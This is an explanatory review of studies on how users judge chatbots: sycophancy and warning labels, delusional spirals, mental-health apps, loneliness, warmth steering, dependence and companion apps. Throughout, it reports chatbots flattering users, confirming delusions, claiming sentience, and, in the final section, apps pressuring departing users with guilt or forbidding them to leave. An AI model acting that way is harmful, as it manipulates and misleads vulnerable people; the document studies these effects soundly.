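If people don't notice a chatbot's flattery, the company could tell them about it, and some American legislators have proposed warning labels on chatbots. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. All the participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with the agreeing version of GPT-4o that Cheng and colleagues had used in their earlier live chats.

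One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was AI, not human. Another added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest also said that this behavior had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any measure. The table gives the effects of the other two labels, compared with no label, as d. Negative numbers mean lower scores.

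| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The effects in the top four rows are statistically detectable, but those in the bottom two are not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a chatbot without making them less susceptible to it, and may therefore give a false sense of protection.

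There is fairly good evidence that the labels have no worthwhile effect on willingness to repair the relationship. Before the experiment, the researchers chose 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about, and the confidence interval for the strongest label runs only from −0.12 to 0.09. The result for feeling in the right is less clear. The estimates of −0.08 and −0.09 are not much smaller than the −0.11 for objectivity, and their confidence intervals extend to about −0.20, so a worthwhile reduction remains possible.

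The labels also had little effect on what people thought of the chatbot. A banner lowered perceived objectivity by only 0.11, which would make little difference even to a user whose opinions depended entirely on how objective she thought the chatbot was. The experiment shows that a banner is a weak remedy, but not that a chatbot will still influence somebody who fully realises it is flattering her.

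Ibrahim and colleagues offer three possible explanations. One is that labels may affect people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood and cared for. This fits their finding that no label changed how understood, validated or cared for people felt, and earlier research they cite in which flattery affected people who knew it was insincere.

Another possibility is that people don't think a general warning applies to them, as the third-person effect would predict. A woman may accept that chatbots flatter people and still think the chatbot is right about her quarrel. The label's phrase "even when you are wrong" gives her no information about whether she is wrong. The experiment did not measure whether people thought the warning applied to them, so it cannot test this explanation.

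People who saw the two warnings trusted the chatbot less and, if anything, felt slightly less in the right. These results show little sign of another effect the researchers suggest, that a label may give people a false sense that they understand the system, which can make them rely on it more.

Warnings did no better with the writing assistants. Williams-Ceci's team told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in their attitudes. These warnings were about the actual slant of the assistant participants used, so their failure is stronger evidence against warnings than the failure of a general banner. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, now writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help, Science News reports. Unlike a warning label, this gives him a record of what he thought beforehand.

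### What users detect by themselves

Some users notice that a chatbot is flattering them without being prompted by researchers. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. Wording was the easiest sign to spot. People complained that replies opened with "Perfect" or "Beautiful", or called an ordinary question brilliant.

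Other users tested their chatbots. One gave ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Others asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed, pretended to be somebody else, or checked with another chatbot, a search engine or a book. The woman with the forgotten birthday could test her chatbot by describing the quarrel as her sister would. If it then takes the sister's side, she has learned that its first verdict was unreliable.

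These tests work because they provide a comparison that a single conversation lacks. They are better than looking for compliments, since the experiments on political talk suggest that compliments aren't what changes people's minds. One Reddit user had learned to skim past praise to "where the actual content starts", but any one-sided selection of facts would be in that content. Asking another chatbot is a weaker test if that chatbot has the same tendency. Some of the Claude users who believed they had a cosmic identity cited other chatbots' answers as further proof.

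Users sometimes learn from other people that a chatbot flatters its users. One user was convinced that a project would succeed until many others began saying that ChatGPT's people-pleasing was intentional. The user then gave up on the project and wrote, "I can't tell what's real anymore." Learning about the flattery did not show whether the project was any good, so the user may have gone from too much confidence to too little.

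We cannot use the Reddit discussions to estimate how many users notice. The researchers found them by searching for 73 terms, including "sycophantic", "flattery" and "delusions", so they mostly collected posts from people who already had something to say on the subject. A user who took ChatGPT's praise at face value would have no reason to write such a post. The study's percentages, such as 9.5 per cent of discussions with serious concerns and 10 per cent with positive feelings, are keyword counts, and the search terms also included words as broad as "letter", "press" and "conversation". These percentages cannot be applied to ChatGPT users in general, or even to users of the forum.

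Some of the positive comments came from people who recognised the constant validation and valued it during a crisis or after an abusive relationship. They may have been right to value it, since a person who has been told for years that everything is her fault could be closer to the truth after a month of being told the opposite.

### Delusional spirals

In the most serious cases, a user and a chatbot build up a delusion together over thousands of messages. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence, so a person who has one will have difficulty recognising it. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 users with such experiences in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They used an AI model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots'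 messages showed signs of sycophancy, and about a fifth misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, so it cannot establish that sycophancy caused the delusions.

How the researchers obtained the logs matters more here. Some came from users who had concluded that a chatbot had harmed them, and others came from relatives. Many came through the Human Line Project, which supports people with such experiences, and journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories. One user had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, so somebody else must have supplied that log.

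Some people therefore come to recognise what happened, but the sample cannot be used to estimate how many do or how long it takes, because it includes only cases where the user or someone else had already raised concerns. It leaves out anyone who still believes the delusion and whose family has not connected it with a chatbot.

Users may have doubts well before that point. Sharma and colleagues found that some Claude users with elaborate beliefs about persecution repeatedly asked, "am I crazy?" The question was sensible, but they asked the chatbot that had been confirming their fears, and it reassured them. A sister or friend outside the conversation would have been a better person to ask, because she would remember what they used to believe.

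## Whether users can tell that a chatbot made them feel better

A user who feels less miserable than she did last month is probably right about her mood, as the statin patients were about their symptoms, but she may be wrong about the cause. If her mood has improved since she began talking to a chatbot, the chatbot may have helped, but the improvement could also have come from the end of a bad month, the hope of being helped, or spending half an hour a day on something she enjoys.

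### Starting at a low point

People are more likely to look for emotional support in a bad month than in a good one. This leads to regression to the mean. If we select people because they score unusually low, their next scores will on average be closer to their usual level, whatever they do in between.

Suppose 900 people have access to a chatbot that has no effect on anyone. Half have a usual mood score of 60, and the other half 50. In any month, a third of each half score 10 points above their usual level, a third score at it, and a third score 10 points below it. One month's mood doesn't affect the next. People start using the chatbot in a month when they score 50 or less.

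| Usual score | Score when they start | People | Average score a month later | Feel better | Feel the same | Feel worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 150 | 60 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 40 | 150 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| All users | 46.7 (average) | 450 | 53.3 | 250 | 150 | 50 |

The average user's score rises by nearly 7 points in a month, although the chatbot has no effect and nobody's usual mood changes. If users judge the chatbot by how they have felt since they started using it, those who think it helped will outnumber those who think it hurt by five to one.

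A user can partly correct for this by comparing her present mood with her usual mood instead of her mood on the day she started. The 150 people in the top row would then see that they are only back to normal. But this requires her to remember her usual mood accurately, and it doesn't help with natural recovery, in which the usual mood itself improves. Someone who starts using a chatbot after a divorce may have been unhappy for a year and may be about to get better anyway. Only a comparison group can show how much of that recovery would have happened without the chatbot.

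### A large improvement with no comparison group

Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, followed 305 American adults who used Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, is among the researchers' employers. Over six weeks, users' average score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, fell from 15.5 to 10.8, a reported effect size of d = 0.80.

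The study had no comparison group, so this is the difference between the same people before and after using the chatbot. It would be a large effect if it were the difference between people with and without the chatbot.

The study also included only people who started with a score of at least 10 on the PHQ or the GAD, a common threshold for moderate depression or anxiety. Many had other help, with 36 per cent taking psychiatric medication and 24 per cent seeing a therapist. The 305 participants came from 1,808 user records and all had to complete at least one follow-up questionnaire, so the study left out anyone who tried Ash once, disliked it and never came back.

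Hull and colleagues accept that natural recovery or a placebo effect could explain some of the improvement, but they think the improvement is too large for these to explain all of it. They cite a typical placebo effect of 0.28 in trials of digital treatments, and a 12.5 per cent rate of spontaneous remission from depression. These benchmarks make it plausible that Ash did some good, but they come from other groups of people, so they can't show how much these 305 people would have improved without Ash.

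After six weeks, only 4.6 per cent of users reported no progress on the personal goals they had set at the start. But when the researchers grouped users by how their depression, anxiety, social support and daily activity had changed, they classed 48 per cent as "non-responders", whose scores had stayed fairly flat.

Some of these people may have made progress that the questionnaires did not cover, such as getting back in touch with a brother. Others who had made no progress may have stopped answering. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many users reported progress when their symptoms had barely changed.

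### How much of an improvement the app caused

A trial in Mexico shows how much distressed people can improve without a chatbot. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) recruited 1,964 women with at least mild distress through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They gave a random half free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI chatbot with a mood diary and guided exercises. The app draws on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and take up activities that improve their mood. The other women had to wait six months for access.

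Over the six months, the app improved an index of mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, which is within the range of effects reported for psychotherapy. Half of the women with the app had at least moderate depression at follow-up, compared with 62 per cent of those without it. Severe depression and severe anxiety were also less common in the app group, so the app does not seem to have made a group of women seriously ill while improving the average.

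But the women without the app improved too. Both groups started with an average of about 31 out of 100 on the WHO-5, the well-being questionnaire. The table separates the rise that occurred without the app from the extra rise the app caused.

| Time since the start | Rise without the app (points) | Extra rise caused by the app (points) | App's share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.7 | 5.5 | 67% |
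| 2 months | 4.3 | 5.7 | 57% |
| 6 months | 7.0 | 4.6 | 40% |

The rise without the app probably came from a combination of regression to the mean, natural recovery and help from elsewhere, since about 15 per cent of these women had seen a psychologist or other therapist in the previous month. The trial cannot separate these causes, but all of them would also have contributed to any rise among women with the app.

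If she judged the app by how she had felt since she got it, she would be right that it had helped. On average, she would overestimate its effect by half after one month, and after six months her estimate would be about two and a half times the actual effect. Her judgement became less accurate with time because the background improvement kept growing while the app's contribution did not, yet people usually become surer of a judgement as they gain experience.

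The women in the comparison group knew they didn't have the app, so the measured effect may include the benefit of expecting to be helped. It is less likely that women with the app exaggerated to please the researchers. At the end of the study, Angelucci and colleagues told a random fifth of respondents that the research team expected the app to improve well-being, then asked some of the questions again. Hearing this did not lead women with the app to report better mental health.

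Users could also underrate an app like this. The share of women with access who used it fell from 82 per cent in the first week to 10 per cent in the last week, but the benefit persisted. At three months, the researchers extended access for a random half of the app group. These women used the app 39 per cent more in total but were no better off at six months.

Angelucci and colleagues think the women had learned habits that outlasted their use of the app. Six months after the start, the app group reported following a sleep routine, doing breathing exercises and setting boundaries with other people on more days a week than the comparison group. A woman who still slept better because of a routine she had learned months earlier might well credit the routine rather than the app, or simply think of herself as someone who now sleeps well. Access to the app also made women 35 per cent more likely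 to have seen a therapist in the past month. Therapy explained at most about 5 per cent of the improvement, but a woman who had started seeing a therapist would have an obvious reason to credit the therapist.

Experts also underestimated the app's effect. The researchers asked 25 of them to predict its effect on mental health after three weeks, and their median answer was 0.13 standard deviations. The measured effect after a month was 0.30.

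### Whether any conversation would do

The Mexican trial compared an app with no app, so it could not show which part of the app mattered. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) reports a small trial that included a second chatbot. It assigned 147 adults to nine sessions with a therapy chatbot over three weeks, nine conversations with ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, or neither.

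Depression scores fell more in both chatbot groups than in the group with no chatbot (d = 0.47 for the therapy chatbot and d = 0.44 for ChatGPT). Neither chatbot had a clear effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. Many people also dropped out, so even the fall in depression scores is a tentative result.

The two chatbots differed by 0.03 on that first measure. If the true difference is that small, someone who improved with the therapy chatbot could correctly say that the sessions had helped, but would be wrong to credit its therapeutic method, since she might have done as well by typing her worries into ChatGPT. But the confidence interval is wide enough to include a difference of about 0.4 in favor of either chatbot.

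In the British advice trial, Luettgau and colleagues compared advice on personal problems with a chat about hobbies. Both kinds of conversation gave people a lift, but it was slightly smaller for those who had discussed a problem, by 0.09 on a score that combined ten questionnaires. That isn't surprising, since most people would find hobbies more cheerful to talk about than their problems. Two to three weeks later, both the lift and the difference had faded.

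Someone who judged the advice by how she felt when she closed the chat would therefore have been a little too harsh. Feeling good or slightly uncomfortable right after a serious conversation is weak evidence of whether it did harm or lasting good.

The hobby chatbot gave advice too, and many people followed it. The table compares the two groups at follow-up.

| Result after two to three weeks | Personal advice | Hobby chat |
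|---|---|---|
| Share who said they had followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| How much more highly followers rated its value than non-followers (five-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| How much more followers' well-being had improved than non-followers' (combined score) | 0.11 | 0.17 |

People who had followed the advice had improved more than people who had not, and they gave the advice more credit, so in that sense their ratings matched their improvement. But the same pattern appeared when the advice was about a hobby, so it provides little evidence about whether discussing a personal problem had helped.

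Acting on almost any suggestion may do people some good. Or people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better soon afterwards. The researchers also suggest that some participants may have reported following the advice and feeling better because they thought the study expected it. They could not randomly assign people to follow advice, so they cannot tell these explanations apart.

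People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. Luettgau and colleagues had AI models grade the advice in each conversation by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. More than 60 per cent of people followed high-stakes advice, and 62 per cent of those who had brought a very severe problem followed the advice they got.

The researchers take this as a sign that users do not adjust their trust to how serious a mistake would be. The worry is reasonable, although the habit probably did little damage here, because the reviewers judged only 0.09 per cent of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful and a filter had replaced these before anyone saw them. People who follow most of the advice they get also have few chances to find out what happens when they ignore it.

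The trial also gave no sign that users, as a group, imagined a benefit from discussing personal problems. On average, people in the advice group had no better lasting well-being than people in the hobby group, and they did not rate the value of their advice any higher either. This is weak evidence that users judge accurately, because people who gave every conversation the same middling rating would have produced the same result.

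A comparison within the advice group was a harder test. For a random half of these people, GPT-4o had access to personal details, such as their age and their answers to earlier questions. Their well-being at follow-up was slightly better than the other half's, by 0.05. Those who followed personalised advice also rated it slightly higher than others rated the unpersonalised advice they followed. The ratings therefore matched the direction of a small benefit, at least when averaged over hundreds of people.

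### Relief that people do not expect

People can also expect too little from a chatbot. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people recruited online to spend 15 minutes chatting with a companion chatbot, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Participants predicted whether the activity would leave them feeling more or less lonely and connected, then rated afterwards how it had left them feeling. They also completed a short loneliness questionnaire before and after the activity. Higher numbers on all of these scales mean more loneliness.

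| Activity | Predicted feeling | Reported feeling | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 43.6 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Another person | 36.3 | 32.9 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 45.1 | 36.8 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 61.2 | 63.7 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Participants expected the chatbot to make them feel a little less lonely, but they reported about 9 points more relief than they had predicted. They made nearly the same mistake about YouTube, so the error may come from low expectations of screens in general. Their predictions about doing nothing or talking to a person were roughly right.

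People can discover that this prediction is wrong by trying the chatbot for 15 minutes, so the mistake matters mostly for those who never try one. Some of the many Americans who told Pew that chatbots hurt lonely people may be avoiding a source of brief relief.

The results also show that a before-and-after comparison can underestimate or overestimate a chatbot's benefit, depending on how the user would otherwise have spent the time. Loneliness fell by about 7 points among people with the chatbot but rose by about 5 among people who sat alone with nothing to do, so the chatbot's effect was closer to 12 points for someone who would otherwise have done nothing. Loneliness fell by 3 points among people who watched YouTube, so the effect was about 4 points for someone who would otherwise have done that.

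These figures are rough, because each group in the table had only 37 to 58 people. The researchers excluded about half of the original 601 participants for failing a comprehension question, but the results were similar when they included them. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, so current chatbots may well provide more relief.

A single conversation cannot show whether the relief lasts. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version of the paper published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, includes a study in which people talked to a companion every day for a week. The paper describes the result as "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". People could feel less lonely after every conversation and still be just as lonely the next morning.

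### Relief that does not last

Li, Folk and colleagues tested for a lasting effect by assigning 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). The students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

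At the end, only the students who had texted another person were less lonely. The chatbot did no more to reduce loneliness than the journal. Li told UBC that the team had expected the chatbot to help about as much as the fellow student.

The chatbot had still made students feel better at the time. Li told 404 Media that people feel less lonely or more connected when researchers ask them right after a conversation with AI. Fisher writes in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that students generally felt good while chatting with either the chatbot or the other student. But the researchers wrote that the relief from AI was "not durable enough to shift people's overall sense of loneliness over time".

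A student who chatted with the bot every evening could therefore be right that it cheered her up each time, but she would be wrong to conclude that it was making her less lonely. She could not detect this mistake from how she felt after a chat, because texting a person felt good too. She would learn more by comparing how lonely she felt on an ordinary afternoon, several hours after her last chat, with how lonely she had felt on similar afternoons before she started using the bot.

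It isn't clear why the fellow student had a more lasting effect. Perhaps a person on the same campus can become a friend, or at least shows a new student that somebody there is willing to talk to her. If so, the advantage might be smaller for people who text a stranger they will never meet.

The chatbot may still have been useful to these students, since a pleasant quarter of an hour is worth something even if its effect is gone by morning. Many people who turn to a chatbot at night also have no fellow student willing to text with them. For them, the journal is the more relevant comparison, and the chatbot's advantage over the journal was brief comfort. Two weeks may also be too short for some effects to appear, but studies that follow companion users for a year can't use random assignment.

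The chatbots' different purposes may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the Mexican trial. Mindsurf was built to teach habits that women could use without it, and the benefit lasted after most of them had stopped opening the app. The students' chatbot offered company, which ended with the conversation. The two studies differ in many other ways, including their participants, length and outcome, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. A user could still apply it by asking whether she now does anything differently when she isn't using the chatbot.

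### Whether feeling understood predicts improvement

Users may also judge a chatbot by whether it seems to understand them. In psychotherapy, feeling understood is part of what therapists call the working alliance, which also includes a bond with the therapist and agreement about the goals of treatment and how to reach them. Patients who report a stronger alliance tend to improve more.

Hull and colleagues found the same pattern with Ash. Users rated their alliance with it at 3.96 out of 5 on average, similar to ratings of human therapists. Those who gave higher ratings after two weeks had larger falls in depression and anxiety by week six. The ratings accounted for about 9 per cent of the differences between users in how much their depression improved, and 11 per cent for anxiety. A user who feels after two weeks that Ash understands what she is trying to do is therefore somewhat more likely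 to get better, but that feeling does not reliably predict whether she will.

High alliance ratings may also be partly a result of getting better. The users who improved fastest gave the highest ratings, averaging 53 out of 60, compared with 42 among the non-responders. But the fast improvers' average symptoms had already fallen below the clinical threshold by week two, when they gave those ratings. People whose mood has just lifted may think more warmly of whatever they have been talking to. The study also had no comparison group, so it can show only that alliance predicts who improves. Hopeful people, for example, might take to a chatbot more easily and also recover sooner even without one.

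De Freitas and colleagues have better evidence for short-term relief, because they varied the chatbot. They compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simpler chatbot limited to basic tasks. In their analysis, how heard people felt explained more of the fall in loneliness than how competently the chatbot conversed. The researchers controlled which chatbot people used but not how heard they felt, so something else about the empathetic version could have helped. Still, feeling heard seems to be a reasonable sign that a conversation has eased someone's loneliness for the moment. The students who chatted with a supportive bot for two weeks often felt this relief, but they ended up no less lonely than those who wrote one sentence a day.

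## Whether wanting to come back is a sign of benefit

A user who cannot tell whether her chats have made her less lonely may reason instead that she wouldn't keep going back if they did nothing for her. Johansson, who pays for ChatGPT and uses it every day, could make this argument fairly convincingly. People drop plenty of things that bore or disappoint them, and companion apps lose many of their users over time, so someone who stays probably gets something from it. That might be real help, but it might also be a pleasant habit or a conversation with no natural stopping point.

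People can also lose the wish to use an app that is still helping them. In the Mexican trial, the benefit lasted after most women had stopped using the app, so a woman who judged the app by whether she wanted to open it would have wrongly concluded that it had stopped helping.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two normally go together, as when someone enjoys a meal and wants to go back to the restaurant. But a man may check his phone forty times in an evening, enjoy hardly any of it, and still feel restless without the phone. The distinction comes largely from research on addiction. Robinson and Berridge argued that repeated drug use can make people want a drug more and more even though they enjoy it no more than before.

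A user can also want and like a chatbot without being better off for having it. Wanting to return is good evidence of benefit only if the chatbots people want more also do them more good. Researchers can test this by making a chatbot more attractive and checking whether its users are better off.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful test of this kind in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They needed several versions of one chatbot that differed as little as possible except in how strongly each encouraged a relationship with the user. They started with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta.

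A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers used thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and one distant, to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal numbers makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely. Multiplying the vector by a number changes the strength of the effect. With a multiplier of +1, the chatbot is warm, shows interest in the user, and claims to have feelings and experiences. At 0 it is the ordinary model, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

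A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a chatbot to abandon an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The researchers then recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly chose each person's dose (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), whether the chatbot remembered earlier chats, and whether the conversations were about personal matters or government policy. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

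After every chat, people in the four-week trial rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was. Once a week they also rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it as their main measure of wanting. The table shows how much higher the warm versions (+0.5 and +1) scored than the cold ones (−0.5 and −1), in points out of 100.

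| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.8 |
| Helpful | +0.2 |

The warm versions became slightly less engaging with each session, and the cold ones slightly more so. People also felt less understood as the month went on, by 1.7 points a week across all versions and a little faster with the warm ones. But separation distress, or sadness at leaving the chatbot, rose by 1.9 points a week, also a little faster with the warm versions.

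Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid task that 93 per cent of them said they had enjoyed. Losing the task could have caused some of the sadness, but it cannot explain the six-point gap between the warm and cold versions, because both groups were losing the same pay.

Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at a warmth level of around +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because people find a machine's claims of deep feeling off-putting. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from various companies on the same scale, and the median model released in 2025 scored about +0.3, fairly close to the peak.

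### What the extra wanting was worth

The researchers measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social contact before and after the four weeks, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Average emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between people who used warm and cold versions (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health was 0.04 standard deviations higher with the warm versions (−0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals exclude even a small effect of 0.2. The warm versions made people want more AI company but did not measurably improve their emotional or social health.

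After a chat, people who used a warm version of the chatbot felt better than people who used a cold one by 2.5 points out of 100. The mood improvement from the warm versions shrank over the month.

These results compare two manners of chatbot, so they cannot show whether either was better than none. The nearest thing to a group without a chatbot is the people who had only one session, but the researchers did not randomly decide who joined which study. People who discussed personal matters for a month ended up with almost the same emotional health as the single-session group, a difference of 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.07). People who debated policy for a month did slightly better than the single-session group, by 0.09. (The paper's interval for this figure, 0.08 to 0.25, fits it so badly that one of the numbers may be a misprint.)

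The four-week trial assigned conversation topics at random, and people's emotional health was 0.06 lower after personal conversations than after policy debates (−0.11 to −0.01). The difference is tiny, and comparison with the single-session group suggests that the debates did some good rather than that the personal conversations did harm.

Users' helpfulness ratings were a better guide to whether a chatbot benefited them than their wish for more AI company was. They rated warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout the month, and they rated personal conversations 4.3 points less helpful than policy debates, in line with the small difference in emotional health. Their wish for more AI company was 5.8 points higher after a warm chatbot than after a cold one, and 7.5 points higher after personal conversations than after policy debates, although neither warm chatbots nor personal conversations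 did more for their health.

Two comparisons are too few to show that ratings of helpfulness reflect benefit, and people may have called a debate helpful only because they learned something about policy. Still, users may judge a chatbot's benefit more accurately by asking whether it helps them than by asking whether they want to go back.

### How far to trust the result

Kirk and colleagues also looked at how liking and wanting changed in individuals over the month. Both rose for 45 per cent of people and fell for 18 per cent. Another 14 per cent came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23 per cent came to want it more while liking it less. The researchers see this last pattern as a signal of dependency, and estimate that a warm chatbot produces one extra case for every 23 people who use it instead of a cold one.

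This does not mean that 23 per cent of users became dependent. The sorting depends only on whether each person's scores were rising or falling, so someone whose enjoyment fell by one point counts the same as someone who came to dislike the chatbot. Sadness also rose for people in general in the final week, which would have moved many of them into the "wanting more" groups.

The trial also measured wanting mostly by asking participants about it. Because they were paid to turn up, their attendance didn't show whether they would have come back by choice. In one test of behavior at the end, participants could either finish at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent said goodbye. On average, people with warm versions were no more likely to do so than people with cold ones, partly because many people with the coldest version also said goodbye.

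The other effects were modest, and they came from short daily chats with a single, now old model. Someone who talks to a current companion chatbot for two hours a night might become much more attached to it or benefit more from it. Four weeks is also too short to show why people keep using a companion for a year.

### Time spent with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another four-week trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The 981 people who completed it used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and asked them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether using it was better or worse than not using it.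 Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers say that holidays or the season might explain that.

The trial measured emotional dependence by how distressed people felt when away from the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it. Problematic use meant excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. The top three rows of the table compare randomly assigned groups. The bottom row shows a correlation with the time people chose to spend with the chatbot. Its size can't be compared with the others because it is a slope rather than a difference between groups.

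| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

Loneliness was scored from 1 to 4 and dependence from 1 to 5, so the differences between groups are very small. People who used the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.4 for people who typed, yet they reported slightly less dependence than people who typed for the same amount of time.

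Holding time constant weakens that comparison, however, because the voice led people to stay longer. Six minutes a day was ordinary for users of the engaging voice but a lot for text users. Adjusting for time compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users, who may have been more prone to dependence anyway. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it made the groups alike overall but not at each level of use. When the researchers allowed the effect of voice to vary with time spent, its advantages faded among people who used it longer, and the neutral voice was associated with more problematic use than text was.

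The bottom row is most relevant to the user's argument. People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, even after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start. ChatGPT may have made them lonelier, but other events could also explain the result. Someone whose partner left in the second week, for example, would probably both chat more and feel lonelier. Either way, the people who went back most were not the ones doing best. Most participants were not heavy users, though. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the highest was under 28. Average dependence after the first week was only 1.45 out of 5.

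### Whether users' reports match their logs

If returning often can be a sign of dependence, it matters whether people know how dependent they are. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) compared what people said in a survey with what they said to the chatbot. The study collected 4,076 survey responses and used an AI model to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Even among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed any given cue rarely or never. Only the top tenth showed the cues regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

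The researchers had both survey answers and enough conversations in English for about 400 heavy users. Those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed more affection, sought more support and attributed more human qualities to it in those conversations. On that question, people described their behavior accurately, at least as a group.

In the trial, people who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional cues when they talked to ChatGPT, but people who reported more dependence after the first week did not. Reports of dependence were more consistent with how much people used ChatGPT, since the tenth of participants who spent the most time with it reported a rise in dependence over the study.

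This doesn't show that people misjudge their own dependence. A man who can't write an email or choose a restaurant without ChatGPT depends on it heavily, but he may never say anything affectionate to it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some dependence questionnaires may mix this practical reliance with emotional reliance.

*Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues that found a more striking gap. In their conversation logs, 92.9 per cent of users showed companionship-style behavior, but only 11.8 per cent said they used AI for companionship. Some users may have been unaware of how they used it. But people can also banter with a chatbot or tell it about a bad day without thinking of companionship as their reason for using it.

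### Messages that arrive at goodbye

A chatbot can also keep people talking after they have decided to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps answered the goodbye with some form of emotional pressure in 37.4 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so a companion app can evidently be built without such messages.

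The researchers then tried these replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and received either a polite farewell or one of five kinds of pressure. They could then leave or keep chatting. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

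| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent after it | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 70 |

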